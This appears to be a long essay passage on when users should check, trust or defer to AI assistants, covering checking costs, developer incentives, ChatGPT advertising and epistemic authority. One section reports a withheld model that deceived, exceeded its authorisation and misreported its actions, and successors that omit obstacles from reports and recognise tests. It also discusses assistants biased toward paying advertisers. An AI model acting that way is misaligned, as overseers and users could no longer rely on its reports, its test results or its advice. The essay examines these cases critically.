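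The rule also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer. Suppose the traveller misreads the conditions in one of every 20 cases where the assistant is right, and loses $50 each time by keeping his old ticket. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, these mistakes cost him an average of about $2.48 per check, more than the $1.60 he gains by catching the assistant's errors, so he would be better off not checking even if checking were free. It assumes, too, that he would follow the answer if he didn't check it. If p were above 20%, he would lose money on average by following it unchecked, and should ignore it unless he could verify it.

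Few people will do this arithmetic before every question, and doing so would use up the attention that trust is supposed to save. But they can apply the rule to types of question. Nguyen gives the example of a researcher who studies how memory fails and questions memory in general, but still acts on her own memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Similarly, someone could decide once to check every drug dose but no recipes, then follow the assistant's recipes without further thought.

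### Making checks cheaper and aiming them better

A developer who accepted this view would begin by lowering c. If the traveller's check cost $1 instead of $3, it would be worth doing even with the more accurate assistant. The assistant could show the relevant sentence of the fare conditions beside its answer, along with the type of ticket it applies to. The sentence should be in the rail company's own wording, because a summary written by the assistant might repeat the original mistake. A summary would make the check quicker but lower d, and the traveller might end up worse protected.

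The developer would also tell users p for different types of question. Someone who knows that the break-even point for his ticket is about 2% can use the fact that the assistant gets 5% of refund questions wrong. An average across all questions would help him much less, since it would mix refunds with recipes, spelling and drug interactions. Developers have an interest in publishing flattering figures, so users would need some assurance that developers were reporting them honestly.

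Finally, the developer would focus monitoring where losses are large. Ferrario warns that people who must put too much effort into using a system become tired and can't keep up the quality of their work with it. With a reminder to "check important information" under every reply, users get the same warning about a pasta recipe as about a pension. It would be better to interrupt them only when a question involves a drug dose, a large payment or a legal deadline.

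Small losses can also add up to large ones. Suppose 10,000 travellers ask the same refund question and receive the same answer, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. None of them should spend $3 checking it. But if the developer could check the answer once, with the same 80% chance of catching an error, and correct it for everyone, that check would be worth $16,000.

### When users don't have the numbers

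The rule's main weakness is that users rarely know p. Ferrario concedes that a doctor usually can't assess the accuracy of a prediction when she has to act on it, because if she knew the truth she wouldn't need the system. She can only use the system's record on similar cases, and it is often unclear which cases are similar. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of painkiller questions wrong overall, but 10% when the person asking has kidney disease. A woman with kidney disease who relies on the overall figure will underestimate the value of a check by a factor of ten.

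She won't be able to correct the figure quickly from her own experience. Suppose she checks 50 answers, with an 80% chance of catching each error, and finds nothing wrong. An assistant that gets 5% of answers wrong would still have about a 13% chance of passing this test. Most people check far fewer than 50 answers on one subject, so reliable estimates have to come from someone who can test many more, such as an outside auditor.

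Not knowing p matters less when the possible loss is very large. The saver with $20,000 at risk should check the answer even if the assistant is wrong only once in 1,000 answers rather than once in 20, so she doesn't need an accurate estimate. The traveller's decision does depend on the estimate, but if he wrongly skips the check when p is 5%, his expected loss is only $5. The rule therefore suggests that people who don't know the error rate should check whenever a mistake could cause a very large loss and a good check takes little time or money. It gives less guidance on moderate losses, or on small ones that recur every day.

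Error rates also change when developers replace the model. Nguyen has a similar worry about Google Search, and thinks it gullible to build new technology into one's life too eagerly, without considering this kind of risk. The checking rule makes the problem worse. Suppose the traveller learns that p is 1% and sensibly stops checking refund answers. If an update raises p to 5%, he should start checking again, but he has given up the checks that might have revealed the change. He could still check one answer in 20, at an average cost of 15 cents per question. But with an error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of catching each error, he would need an average of 25 checks, or 500 questions, to find the first mistake.

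A developer that samples answers given to all its users could detect the same change within days. It could then publish new error rates with each update and tell people which types of answer to start checking again. The notice would have to be prominent, probably more so than a line in the release notes, because people who have stopped questioning a source tend to dismiss ordinary reasons for doubt.

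Better information doesn't help when the losses fall on someone else. Suppose a café owner asks an assistant how much notice pay she owes a part-time worker she is dismissing. A wrong answer would cost the owner $50 in trouble and the worker $2,000 in lost pay. If p is 1% and d is 80%, a $3 check is worth 40 cents to the owner but $16.40 to the two of them together. She can apply the rule correctly to her own losses and still wrongly skip the check, because the rule allows her to count the worker's loss as her own but doesn't require it. She would skip even a $1 check. A law that made her compensate the worker in full would raise her possible loss to $2,050, and checking would then be in her interest, provided the worker found out about the mistake and made a claim.

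## The view that trust can be justified by evidence about the assistant and its developer

An assistant built to steer customers towards profitable painkillers, like the pharmacy chain's, gives bad advice by design. The checking rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that bad answers are accidents that happen at a certain rate, and an error rate on questions of fact won't reveal the steering. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that users therefore need evidence about how capable both the assistant and its developer are and whose interests each serves, and that good enough evidence of this kind can justify a user's trust in an assistant.

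All six authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and Google makes the assistant Gemini, so they were proposing standards for their own employer. They don't obviously favor Google. They write that the pursuit of profit may compete with users' interests, and that a company's internal safeguards may fall short without outside governance. Their paper is a philosophical argument with no experiments.

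### Four conditions

Manzini and colleagues agree with Ryan that AI systems lack motives and cannot truly betray anyone. They still think it makes sense to speak of trusting an assistant, partly because users can trust the people who built it. They also doubt that "reliance" is the better word, because philosophers often describe reliance as counting on regular, predictable behaviour, and large AI systems are frequently hard to predict.

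On their account, users may have two kinds of trust. Competence trust is the expectation that the trusted party can do the task, and alignment trust is the expectation that it acts in line with the user's interests and values. Users can place each kind in the assistant or in its developer, which gives four conditions for trust to be well placed. The table applies them to an assistant that books holidays.

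| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assistant is able to do the task | It confuses two dates and books the wrong week |
| The assistant is aligned with the user's interests and values | It learned about hotels mostly from their own publicity, so it favours those with the best brochures |
| The developer is able to build a capable assistant | Nobody on its staff knows how travel bookings go wrong, so its tests miss common errors |
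| The developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned assistant | It sells hotels a better chance of a recommendation |

In the brochure case nobody intends to mislead the user. Manzini and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem, in which an assistant is trained further on posts from a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss illnesses. Its advice might sound compelling but be unsafe. The developer that sells recommendations, by contrast, gets the behaviour it wanted.

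Trust can be "justified" in the strong sense that the trusted party really is trustworthy, or in the weaker sense that the available evidence gives someone good reasons to think so. The paper is mainly about the weaker sense, in which the evidence permits her to trust but doesn't oblige her to. Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a betrayal of customers' trust, and it also shows that trust can be justified in the weaker sense but not the stronger. Buyers of the company's diesel cars had official test results as evidence, but the cars passed because their software recognised the test and cut emissions while it lasted.

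### Trust, confidence and three levels of evidence

A hospital patient who knows nothing about the staff's motives can still expect proper care, because licensing bodies, professional rules and the law constrain what the staff do. Manzini and colleagues follow earlier philosophers in calling this confidence, or "assured reliance". Confidence depends on outside norms and guarantees, whereas trust depends on beliefs about someone's motives, values or commitments. They report the argument that when the other party may have competing interests, people should look for guarantees and not make themselves vulnerable by trusting.

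Most users of assistants are in the patient's position, since they know nobody at the company and cannot tell what its staff want. So the evidence that Manzini and colleagues recommend would mainly produce confidence. They accept this and say that evidence reduces the need for trust, which makes "justified trust" a slightly odd name for the goal. They expect some need for trust to remain, since nobody can be certain how a complex and opaque system will behave.

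Proponents of this view look for evidence at three levels. At the level of design, they say developers should test whether an assistant is safe and aligned, and also study how people respond to it. A friendly manner might help a child persevere with a maths tutor without giving her false ideas about what the tutor knows. Labelling an assistant an "expert" might well mislead people. Only studies of real use can show whether such features have these effects.

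A company can publish principles, set up internal review, have a team independent of the builders test the assistant, and monitor it after release. Its claims should be precise enough that someone could disprove them if they were false. The claim "no payment from a hotel affects our recommendations" meets this standard, unlike "we put travellers first".

The remaining level is governance by third parties such as regulators, auditors and professional bodies. Manzini and colleagues think this is necessary because companies have conflicting incentives and sometimes have legitimate reasons for secrecy. They also cite the observation that a company can improve its reputation as soon as it signs a pledge, and suffer little if it later breaks that pledge. Third parties also have to deal with divided responsibility. If a travel firm builds its booking assistant on another company's model, a bias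 towards certain hotels could come from either company, and each could blame the other.

### The holiday assistant

Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her tastes, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her.

Suppose two hotels on the same street would suit her equally well. One charges $900 for the week. The other charges $980 and pays the developer $50 for each booking. The assistant recommends the second hotel and tells her that it has a pool, is ten minutes from the beach and has rooms free that week. All of this is true, so a test of factual accuracy would count the answer as correct, but she pays $80 more than she needed to. She could find the cheaper hotel by searching herself, but she wanted the assistant to do that work.

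An honest but incompetent assistant might also have missed the cheaper hotel, so one booking won't show the user which kind she has. Over thousands of bookings, though, honest mistakes should benefit hotels whether or not they pay, while a bought preference will favour the ones that do. An investigator needs a large sample of recommendations and a record of the payments to find that pattern, and the user has neither.

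### Advertising in ChatGPT

This example was speculative when Manzini and colleagues wrote, but OpenAI has since built an advertising business around its assistant. The business began with a pilot on 9 February 2026, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*. In *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, OpenAI reported that it covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, and that over 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. Ads appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise.

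OpenAI denies doing what the holiday assistant's developer does. It says that ads are "clearly labeled and separate from ChatGPT's answers" and don't influence those answers (quoted in AzerNEWS, *ChatGPT Ads rolls out in 26 more countries*). It also says it doesn't share users' conversations with advertisers (Qazinform, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*). But the conversation does affect which ad a person sees, so someone planning meals for a first marathon might get an ad for grocery delivery. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction for the ad space.

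If OpenAI's account is accurate, a hotel can pay to appear below the answer but not to influence it. That is an important difference from the holiday assistant, but only if users notice where the answer ends. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that early ads sat in a shaded box with a conspicuous "sponsored" notice at the top, while the latest format has no box and a less obvious label off to the side. An OpenAI spokesperson told AdExchanger that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad.

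In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (16 September), OpenAI announced tests of Sponsored Agents, which let people click on an ad and chat with an AI agent that represents the business. A shopper might ask one whether a dining table will fit in her room, to use an example from Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026). OpenAI says it labels these chats and keeps them separate from the user's original conversation. A Sponsored Agent could answer every question about the table correctly without mentioning a cheaper table sold elsewhere. Few shoppers would feel cheated by a salesman who did that, because they know whom he works for. But a shopper who has just been talking to ChatGPT may bring the same expectations to a similar-looking chat with a seller.

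Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026) relays a report that two advertising-technology firms will auction ad space that OpenAI hasn't sold itself. OpenAI still controls where and when each ad appears, so it remains solely responsible for keeping ads separate from answers.

An outsider would find it difficult to test that separation. They could ask the same hotel questions on a plan with ads and on a plan without them. But if payments raised the share of answers recommending a certain hotel from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 answers from each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the answers might differ because the plans run different models. OpenAI could do a cleaner test by running the same model on the same questions with the advertising system on and then off, and an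 auditor with access to the system could repeat it.

Even that test would miss an influence through training. A company that earns money from clicks has some reason to train its assistant to keep people talking about things to buy, which wouldn't favour any particular advertiser. OpenAI's denial that advertising influences answers ("advertising does not influence the answers") would cover this only if it applies to how the company trains the model as well as to what happens when a user asks a question. An auditor would have to look at the training goals to check for this influence.

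### Published rules of behaviour

Developers also publish documents about how they want their assistants to treat users, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Both companies want their models to be honest and to avoid sycophancy. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to support people's ties with others and not to encourage emotional reliance on itself. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it.

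These documents are useful evidence because they let outsiders compare an assistant's behaviour with what its developer promised. Some of the promises are fairly easy to test. A researcher can ask questions with known answers, object to the correct replies, and count how often the assistant gives in. Anthropic's standard for dependence is much harder to test, since someone would have to follow users for months and then ask whether they were glad to have relied on Claude so much. Outsiders also can't normally see the instructions a deployer has added, so they may not know whether the developer or the deployer caused a failure.

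A behaviour document is evidence of what a developer intends, so it is mainly useful for judging the developer's motives and commitments. Whether the trained model behaves as intended is a separate question, and the developer usually has the best evidence about it.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to users (The Business Times, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported earlier that day that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose its actions.

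Such misreporting matters even to someone who only wants an answer. If an assistant falsely tells a traveller that it has read the fare conditions for his ticket, he will reasonably think an error less likely and may not read them himself.

The decision counts in OpenAI's favour. The company tested the model, found a fault that users could not easily have found, and gave up a planned product, which is what Manzini and colleagues hope organisational practices will achieve. But OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard for passing and judged the result. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will also investigate the cause itself and plans to keep using the same base model. The public cannot infer from this one rejection how many other models came close to failing.

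OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the company's system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI found both models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". It was candid of OpenAI to publish this. However, comparing the new models with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much better they are than the model the company withheld.

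OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might still behave as usual. If it doesn't, good results will be as misleading as Volkswagen's emissions results, though the model's engineers may not have intended this. The problem affects outside auditors as much as the developer, and it weakens the case for treating test results as sufficient evidence of alignment.

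### Friends and double agents

In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which people place in a friend's intentions, from social trust, which they place in the predictable behaviour of strangers and organisations. Someone who asks a friend to deliver a package relies on the friend's character, while someone who pays the post office relies on a service that laws and technology make dependable. Social trust is close to what Manzini and colleagues call confidence. Schneier's distinction is consistent with the view that so much depends on the company.

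Schneier's main worry is that people will mistake assistants for friends when they are services. Companies already encourage this mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts, and he thinks conversational assistants will make it much harder to avoid. People tend to assume that anything that talks like a person is like a person inside. An assistant sounds like an adviser, but a company built it and decides what it is for. He calls today's internet services "double agents" because they appear to work for their users while also working for their owners, and he expects assistants to be the same. He asks, for example, whether a chatbot recommends a hotel because it is the best deal or because the hotel paid a kickback.

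Schneier's forecast is stronger than his evidence. He infers how AI companies will behave from how search engines and social networks have behaved, but the inference is uncertain because a company that earns its money from subscriptions has some reason to keep its advice honest. Advertising in ChatGPT has made the comparison with search engines closer. But OpenAI says that payment doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, whereas Schneier predicted that the conversational format would hide such influence.

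Schneier disagrees with Manzini and colleagues about developers' motives. They include suitable motives among the conditions for trust, but he thinks a company will behave as badly as the law and its reputation allow, so he would regulate companies rather than rely on their good intentions. He proposes that they owe users duties like those of doctors, lawyers and accountants, whom the law requires to act in their clients' best interests. Under a strict duty of this kind, the holiday developer would be at fault for secretly taking the hotel's $50, and the user wouldn't have to prove that she could have found a better room. That would help her considerably because the bias is so hard to detect, though someone would still have to discover the payment.

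### Healthy distrust

Suppose a developer met all four conditions and had certificates confirming it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that a person may still have good reason for distrust. Their example is a system, certified by independent agencies, that estimates a person's risk of future illness. A health insurer uses it to raise a woman's premiums or refuse her cover. She can reasonably distrust this use of the system even if its scores are not too high, because the insurer would profit if they were. She may also think that no machine should make such a decision.

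They define healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular setting. It can coexist with trust in the same system. Applied to assistants, this suggests that a traveller using ChatGPT on a plan with ads might accept what it tells him about Lisbon's climate in May, but compare prices elsewhere before booking the hotel it suggests. He can do this without understanding the model, as long as he notices when someone could gain from his decision.

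Paaßen and colleagues cite psychological work suggesting that distrust makes people better at spotting false information but also more likely to disbelieve what is true. They also acknowledge that distrust could delay the use of systems that would help people, though they think the delay is worthwhile in many cases.

A more basic difficulty is that distrust has to rest on something else that a person trusts. A doctor can question a machine's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience of similar patients. A patient with no medical training may have only a vague unease, which isn't enough to judge whether the diagnosis is wrong. Even people with good grounds for distrust may be unable to act on them if their employer requires them to use the system or they need it to apply for welfare. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that distrust by individuals is a limited remedy, and that institutions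 and regulation are often needed where individuals can't act.

### Who can judge the evidence?

The woman choosing a hotel could read the company's advertising policy, look for labels, and work out who would profit from her booking. With some patience, she could also read a system card. But she couldn't tell whether the tests it describes were well designed, whether the company left out unfavourable results, or whether it has changed the model since. Manzini and colleagues concede that much of this documentation is for regulators and specialists, and that it will help ordinary people only if someone explains it to them properly.

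So the view does largely move trust from the developer to auditors and regulators. This isn't a fatal objection, because people choose doctors the same way. A patient relies on her surgeon's licence rather than reading the surgeon's examination papers. She is usually right to, because the licensing body knows more than she does and can stop an incompetent surgeon from working.

But the comparison shows that documents a developer publishes about itself lack an independent check. An auditor gives users better evidence than the developer's word if it can inspect payment records and training goals, repeat the developer's tests, and publish its findings without the developer's approval. It should also have something to lose by being wrong, such as its licence. If the developer chooses the auditor, decides what it may see, and can replace it after a bad report, users have little more reason to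 trust the auditor's certificate than the developer's advertising policy. A law that requires audits won't fix this unless it also addresses auditors' access and independence.

The Volkswagen case suggests that the evidence should also cover behaviour outside tests. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the software behaved differently than it did in the laboratory. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent would be for auditors to sample its answers to real users who were not testing it. Those conversations contain details about people's health, debts and families, so users would have to trust the auditors to keep them private as well as to judge the assistant soundly.

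## The view that users should defer to an assistant that knows more

A patient who thinks her operation is unnecessary may still defer to her surgeon, who knows more about such operations. Some philosophers think people should defer to a well-informed AI system in the same way.

Philosophers call a source that deserves deference an epistemic authority ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes a recognised authority as a source that is substantially better placed than a particular person on a particular subject, and that this person correctly believes to be so. A grandmother can therefore be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. Jäger would not normally count a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority can also lapse. If a doctor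 who has always given sound advice prescribes 4,000 pills a day, her patient should stop deferring to her.

### The track-record argument

The main argument for deference comes from political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is roughly that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. In one of his examples, an investor deciding whether to sell some shares knows only that his financial adviser makes the right decision more often than he does. If he always follows her, his rate of mistakes falls to hers, but it stays higher if he sometimes overrides her with his own judgment.

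Linda Zagzebski applied this argument to beliefs in a 2012 book, and *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates the book's main claims. On her view, a person should accept an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what it believes than by working the matter out herself. She should then let the authority's belief replace her own reasons on the question, which is called preemption. She can still remember those reasons, but she should no longer base her belief on them.

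The argument is easy to test with numbers. Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions on whether two drugs are safe together, and the woman with the blood pressure tablets would be right about 70% of them from memory. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and that the errors are independent, so that the assistant does no worse on the questions she gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, the results would on average be:

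| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant is right** | 63 | 27 |
| **The assistant is wrong** | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions, and the assistant is right on 27 of them, or about 79%, so she should follow it when they disagree. If she overruled it in a random quarter of their disagreements, she would get 85 questions right instead of 90. Raz's point holds here, because mixing in her own judgment this way makes her less accurate.

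In general, if the assistant is right with probability a and the user with probability u, the chance that the assistant is right when they disagree is:

a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + (1 − a)u]

This is more than half whenever a is greater than u. But both figures have to apply to the particular question she is asking, and a track record gives only an average over many questions.

### When the user knows something about the case

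Suppose a pharmacist looked up two drugs for her last week and told her not to combine them. She remembers this clearly, so she is 95% reliable on this question. The assistant, which is 90% reliable, now tells her the combination is safe. The chance that it is right and she is wrong is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The chance that she is right and it is wrong is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. Since they disagree, the assistant is right with probability 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, and she should not follow it.

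This result is consistent with following whichever source is more reliable, since she is more reliable than the assistant on this question. It counts against preemption as a policy based on the assistant's average record. If she set aside her own reasons whenever the assistant answered, she would set aside the conversation with the pharmacist, which is her only sign that this case is an exception.

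Some defenders of preemption reply that such cases fall outside the authority's domain. In an example Jäger discusses, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann argue that the layperson can rely on his own eyes, because a question he can settle as well as the astronomer no longer belongs to astronomy. Jäger objects that, oddly, the astronomer would then lose her authority even if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. Even if the reply worked, the layperson would have to keep his own evidence in mind to know that the question was no longer in the astronomer's domain.

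The exception also requires the user to know how good her evidence is. Suppose she feels certain in half of her 34 disagreements with the assistant, but her certainty is unrelated to whether she is right. If she overrules the assistant on those 17 questions, her score falls from 90 to 80. Experiments are needed to find out how well real users pick out the right cases. But the standard for overruling assistants rises as they improve. Against an assistant that is right 99% of the time, even someone who is right 95% of the time should give way, because the assistant will be right in about 84% of their disagreements.

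She might instead know that the assistant is only 60% reliable on questions about her type of tablet. Her own judgment, at 70%, is then more reliable, whatever the assistant's average on other drugs.

### What the user's own opinion is still worth

Even when she should follow the assistant, her own opinion contains information that preemption discards. When she and the assistant agree, their answer is right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95%. When they disagree, the assistant is right only 79% of the time. If she preempts, she will be 90% confident in both situations.

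The difference affects when a user should check. Suppose the traveller loses $200 if he acts on a wrong answer about a refund, and that he is again right on 70% of questions and the assistant on 90%. He can phone the rail company, which costs him $15 in time and exposes 80% of the assistant's errors. If he ignores his own opinion, each call saves an average of $16, so he should phone every time, for a net gain of $100 over 100 questions. If he uses his opinion, a call saves an average of about $33 when he disagrees with the assistant and $7 when he agrees. He should then phone only when they disagree, for a net gain of $610 over the same 100 questions.

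Arnon Keren makes a related objection to the track-record argument in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, although he accepts that preemption is often rational. The investor can only sell or not sell, but Keren points out that someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgment. If the woman suspends judgment whenever she and the assistant disagree, she will end up with three false beliefs instead of ten, but she will also miss 27 true ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse she thinks it is to be wrong than to have no opinion.

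Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that people will still do best by believing when it believes and suspending judgment when it does. This works for an authority that admits when the evidence is inconclusive, but less well for an assistant that presents fabrications as fluently as facts. Whatever she believes, the woman also has to either take the painkiller or not, although she can wait until she has asked someone else.

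Keren adds that a source can be more reliable than the user and still not reliable enough to believe. He imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about a question, and Sue, a student who is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Al would make fewer mistakes by adopting Sue's opinion, but he still wouldn't be justified in believing it. An assistant that gets 55% of questions about inheritance tax right would be like Sue to a user who can only guess.

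All these figures depend on the woman's errors being independent of the assistant's, which is often unrealistic. She may have learned about painkillers from the same websites that supplied the model's training text. Suppose she is wrong about every question that the assistant gets wrong, and about 20 others. The assistant will then be right whenever they disagree, but when they agree, the answer will be right only 87.5% of the time, slightly less than the assistant's overall record. Agreement is even weaker evidence if she asked a leading question, since a sycophantic assistant may have repeated her opinion.

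### Whether an assistant can be an authority

Zagzebski counts satellite navigation as authoritative for a driver, so she doesn't think authority always requires a mind. On some other accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons for them, which would probably exclude current assistants. Rico Hauswald has defended a functional account, on which an authority only needs to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. He applied this account to AI in a 2025 article, *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*, and argued for revising the usual concept of authority so that large language models could qualify. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, calls this approach the "Revisionary Stance" because it adapts concepts designed for people to suit machines.

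Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects the revision, arguing that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Ferrario and two colleagues deny that AI systems can be experts but allow them only a weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute in Zurich.

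A user will make fewer mistakes by following an assistant that is right more often than she is about the question at hand, whether or not anyone can punish it for an error. But accountability helps explain why human authorities deserve deference, because a pharmacist who could lose her licence has a strong reason to look up what she doesn't know. For an assistant, the company behind it bears the responsibility, as in Ryan's argument about trust.

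### Lange's case against preemption

The most developed account of deference to AI is *Epistemic Deference to AI*, by the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025). Lange accepts that some AI systems are better placed than their users, and sometimes than human experts, to judge what is true. But he argues that users should not let AI outputs replace their own reasons, because three familiar objections to such replacement, known as preemption, become stronger when the authority is a machine.

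He begins with the fact that authorities don't know everything. Jäger illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, although the instructor had probably never considered the reasons for the original plan. Lange thinks people are even more likely to make this mistake with AI, because a system with an excellent record and hidden workings can seem infallible, so users may assume that it has already allowed for whatever they know. The woman might suppose that the assistant has taken her kidney disease into account even though she never mentioned it.

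Lange also worries that someone who grows up among misguided authorities and always replaces her own reasons with theirs will have no reasons left that could show her they are wrong. Jäger answers that such leaders aren't really authorities, since they aren't better placed than anyone else, but he admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong ones. According to Lange, AI systems make this situation harder to escape, because they can shape what people read and they don't show hesitation or self-doubt. The claim about self-doubt is too strong for assistants, which sometimes express doubt and sometimes contradict themselves when a user asks the same question twice, although a user who has stopped looking for reasons to doubt them is unlikely to do that.

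His remaining objection is that preemption leaves people without grounds they understand. A doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan it weighed most heavily. If she also sets aside her own medical reasoning, she depends on the system without understanding why it reached its conclusion. This objection has little to do with accuracy, and a defender of the track-record argument could accept less understanding in exchange for more accurate answers. The objection matters more for the doctor, who has to recognise when the system fails, than for the woman with a bad back, who mainly wants a correct answer. Unlike many diagnostic systems, assistants usually give reasons, though the woman may not be able to tell whether they are sound.

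### The total evidence view

Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, on which users add the system's answer to their other reasons and give it great weight. He turns this into the rule that users should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference if any of four conditions holds.

| Condition | How it could arise in the painkiller case |
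|---|---|
| Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the system's validated domain | Testers covered common blood pressure tablets, and hers are rare |
| Signs of unreliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | Pharmacists have found that the assistant often misses interactions with her type of tablet |
| Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or system disagrees | Her pharmacist advises against the combination |
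| Novel evidence: the user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider | She has kidney disease and didn't mention it |

The calculations support the last three conditions fairly directly. If two equally reliable sources disagree and their errors are independent, each is right half the time, so there is no reason to prefer either. But if her cousin, who is right about 60% of the time on such questions, contradicts the assistant, the assistant still has about an 86% chance of being right. The condition therefore has to specify a comparably reliable source, or any contrary opinion would be enough to reject a good answer.

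When none of the conditions holds, Lange's rule is closer to preemption than his description suggests. A user who "otherwise defers" will act just like someone who preempts, and the rule doesn't require her to be less confident because she had expected a different answer. Preemptionists also allow exceptions. Grundmann thinks laypeople may reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, or if the claim contains a logical mistake or implies something false about another subject. The remaining disagreement is about the user's own evidence. Constantin and Grundmann assume that an authority will usually have considered the layperson's reasons already, while Lange wants her to keep them available.

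Whether users should weigh their own evidence alongside an assistant's answer depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose a woman with kidney disease half remembers a warning from a published leaflet. The model's training text may well have contained the same warning, so her memory adds little. But the assistant can't take her kidney disease into account unless it is in the conversation or in stored information about her. This fits Jennifer Lackey's conclusion in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

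### Whether users can apply the conditions

The woman can't tell from an answer about her tablets whether anyone has tested the assistant on such questions, or whether pharmacists have found a pattern of errors in its answers. She has to ask another authority to find out whether it disagrees, and if she asks a pharmacist every time, she hardly needs the assistant.

Novel evidence looks easier because the user already has it, but she has to recognise that it is relevant. She knows that her kidneys are damaged but may not know that this affects which painkillers she can take. The assistant may know how kidney damage affects the choice of painkiller but not that she has it. The novel-evidence condition therefore works best for the people who need the assistant's help least, because they know enough about medicine to realise what to tell it.

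*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") proposes a less demanding attitude. It accepts that trust is unquestioning but pairs it with vigilance, a disposition to suspend that trust when signs of a malfunction appear. Vigilance doesn't include actively searching for such signs, which would be incompatible with trust. It would help the woman if the assistant contradicted itself or recommended an absurd dose. It wouldn't help in an unvalidated domain, because a fluent answer about a drug the assistant was never tested on looks the same as one about a drug it was tested on.

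### Whether a general assistant has a validated domain

Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify for deference. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they undergo rigorous clinical validation, work in a well-defined domain, and let clinicians question unusual results.

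The limits of an imaging system for lung X-rays are obvious because it does only one task. A general assistant accepts almost any question, so its limits are harder to see, and one conversation can cross several of them. The woman might begin by asking about a common painkiller, then ask about doubling the dose, and finish with a question about a herbal supplement. Testers may have thoroughly checked the assistant's answers about the painkiller but never tested it on the supplement.

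Tests can also misrepresent the questions people ask. A typical examination question about drugs includes every fact needed to answer it, such as the patient's age, illnesses and other medicines. The woman mentions only her tablets and her back. An assistant that gets 97% of the examination questions right could do much worse on questions like hers, which leave out something important, even if it knew pharmacology perfectly.

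So scoring well across many subjects doesn't give a general assistant a validated domain. It could have several such domains, each covering a particular kind of question, if someone tested it on realistic questions, including incomplete ones, and repeated the tests when the model changed. The track-record argument would then apply within those domains.

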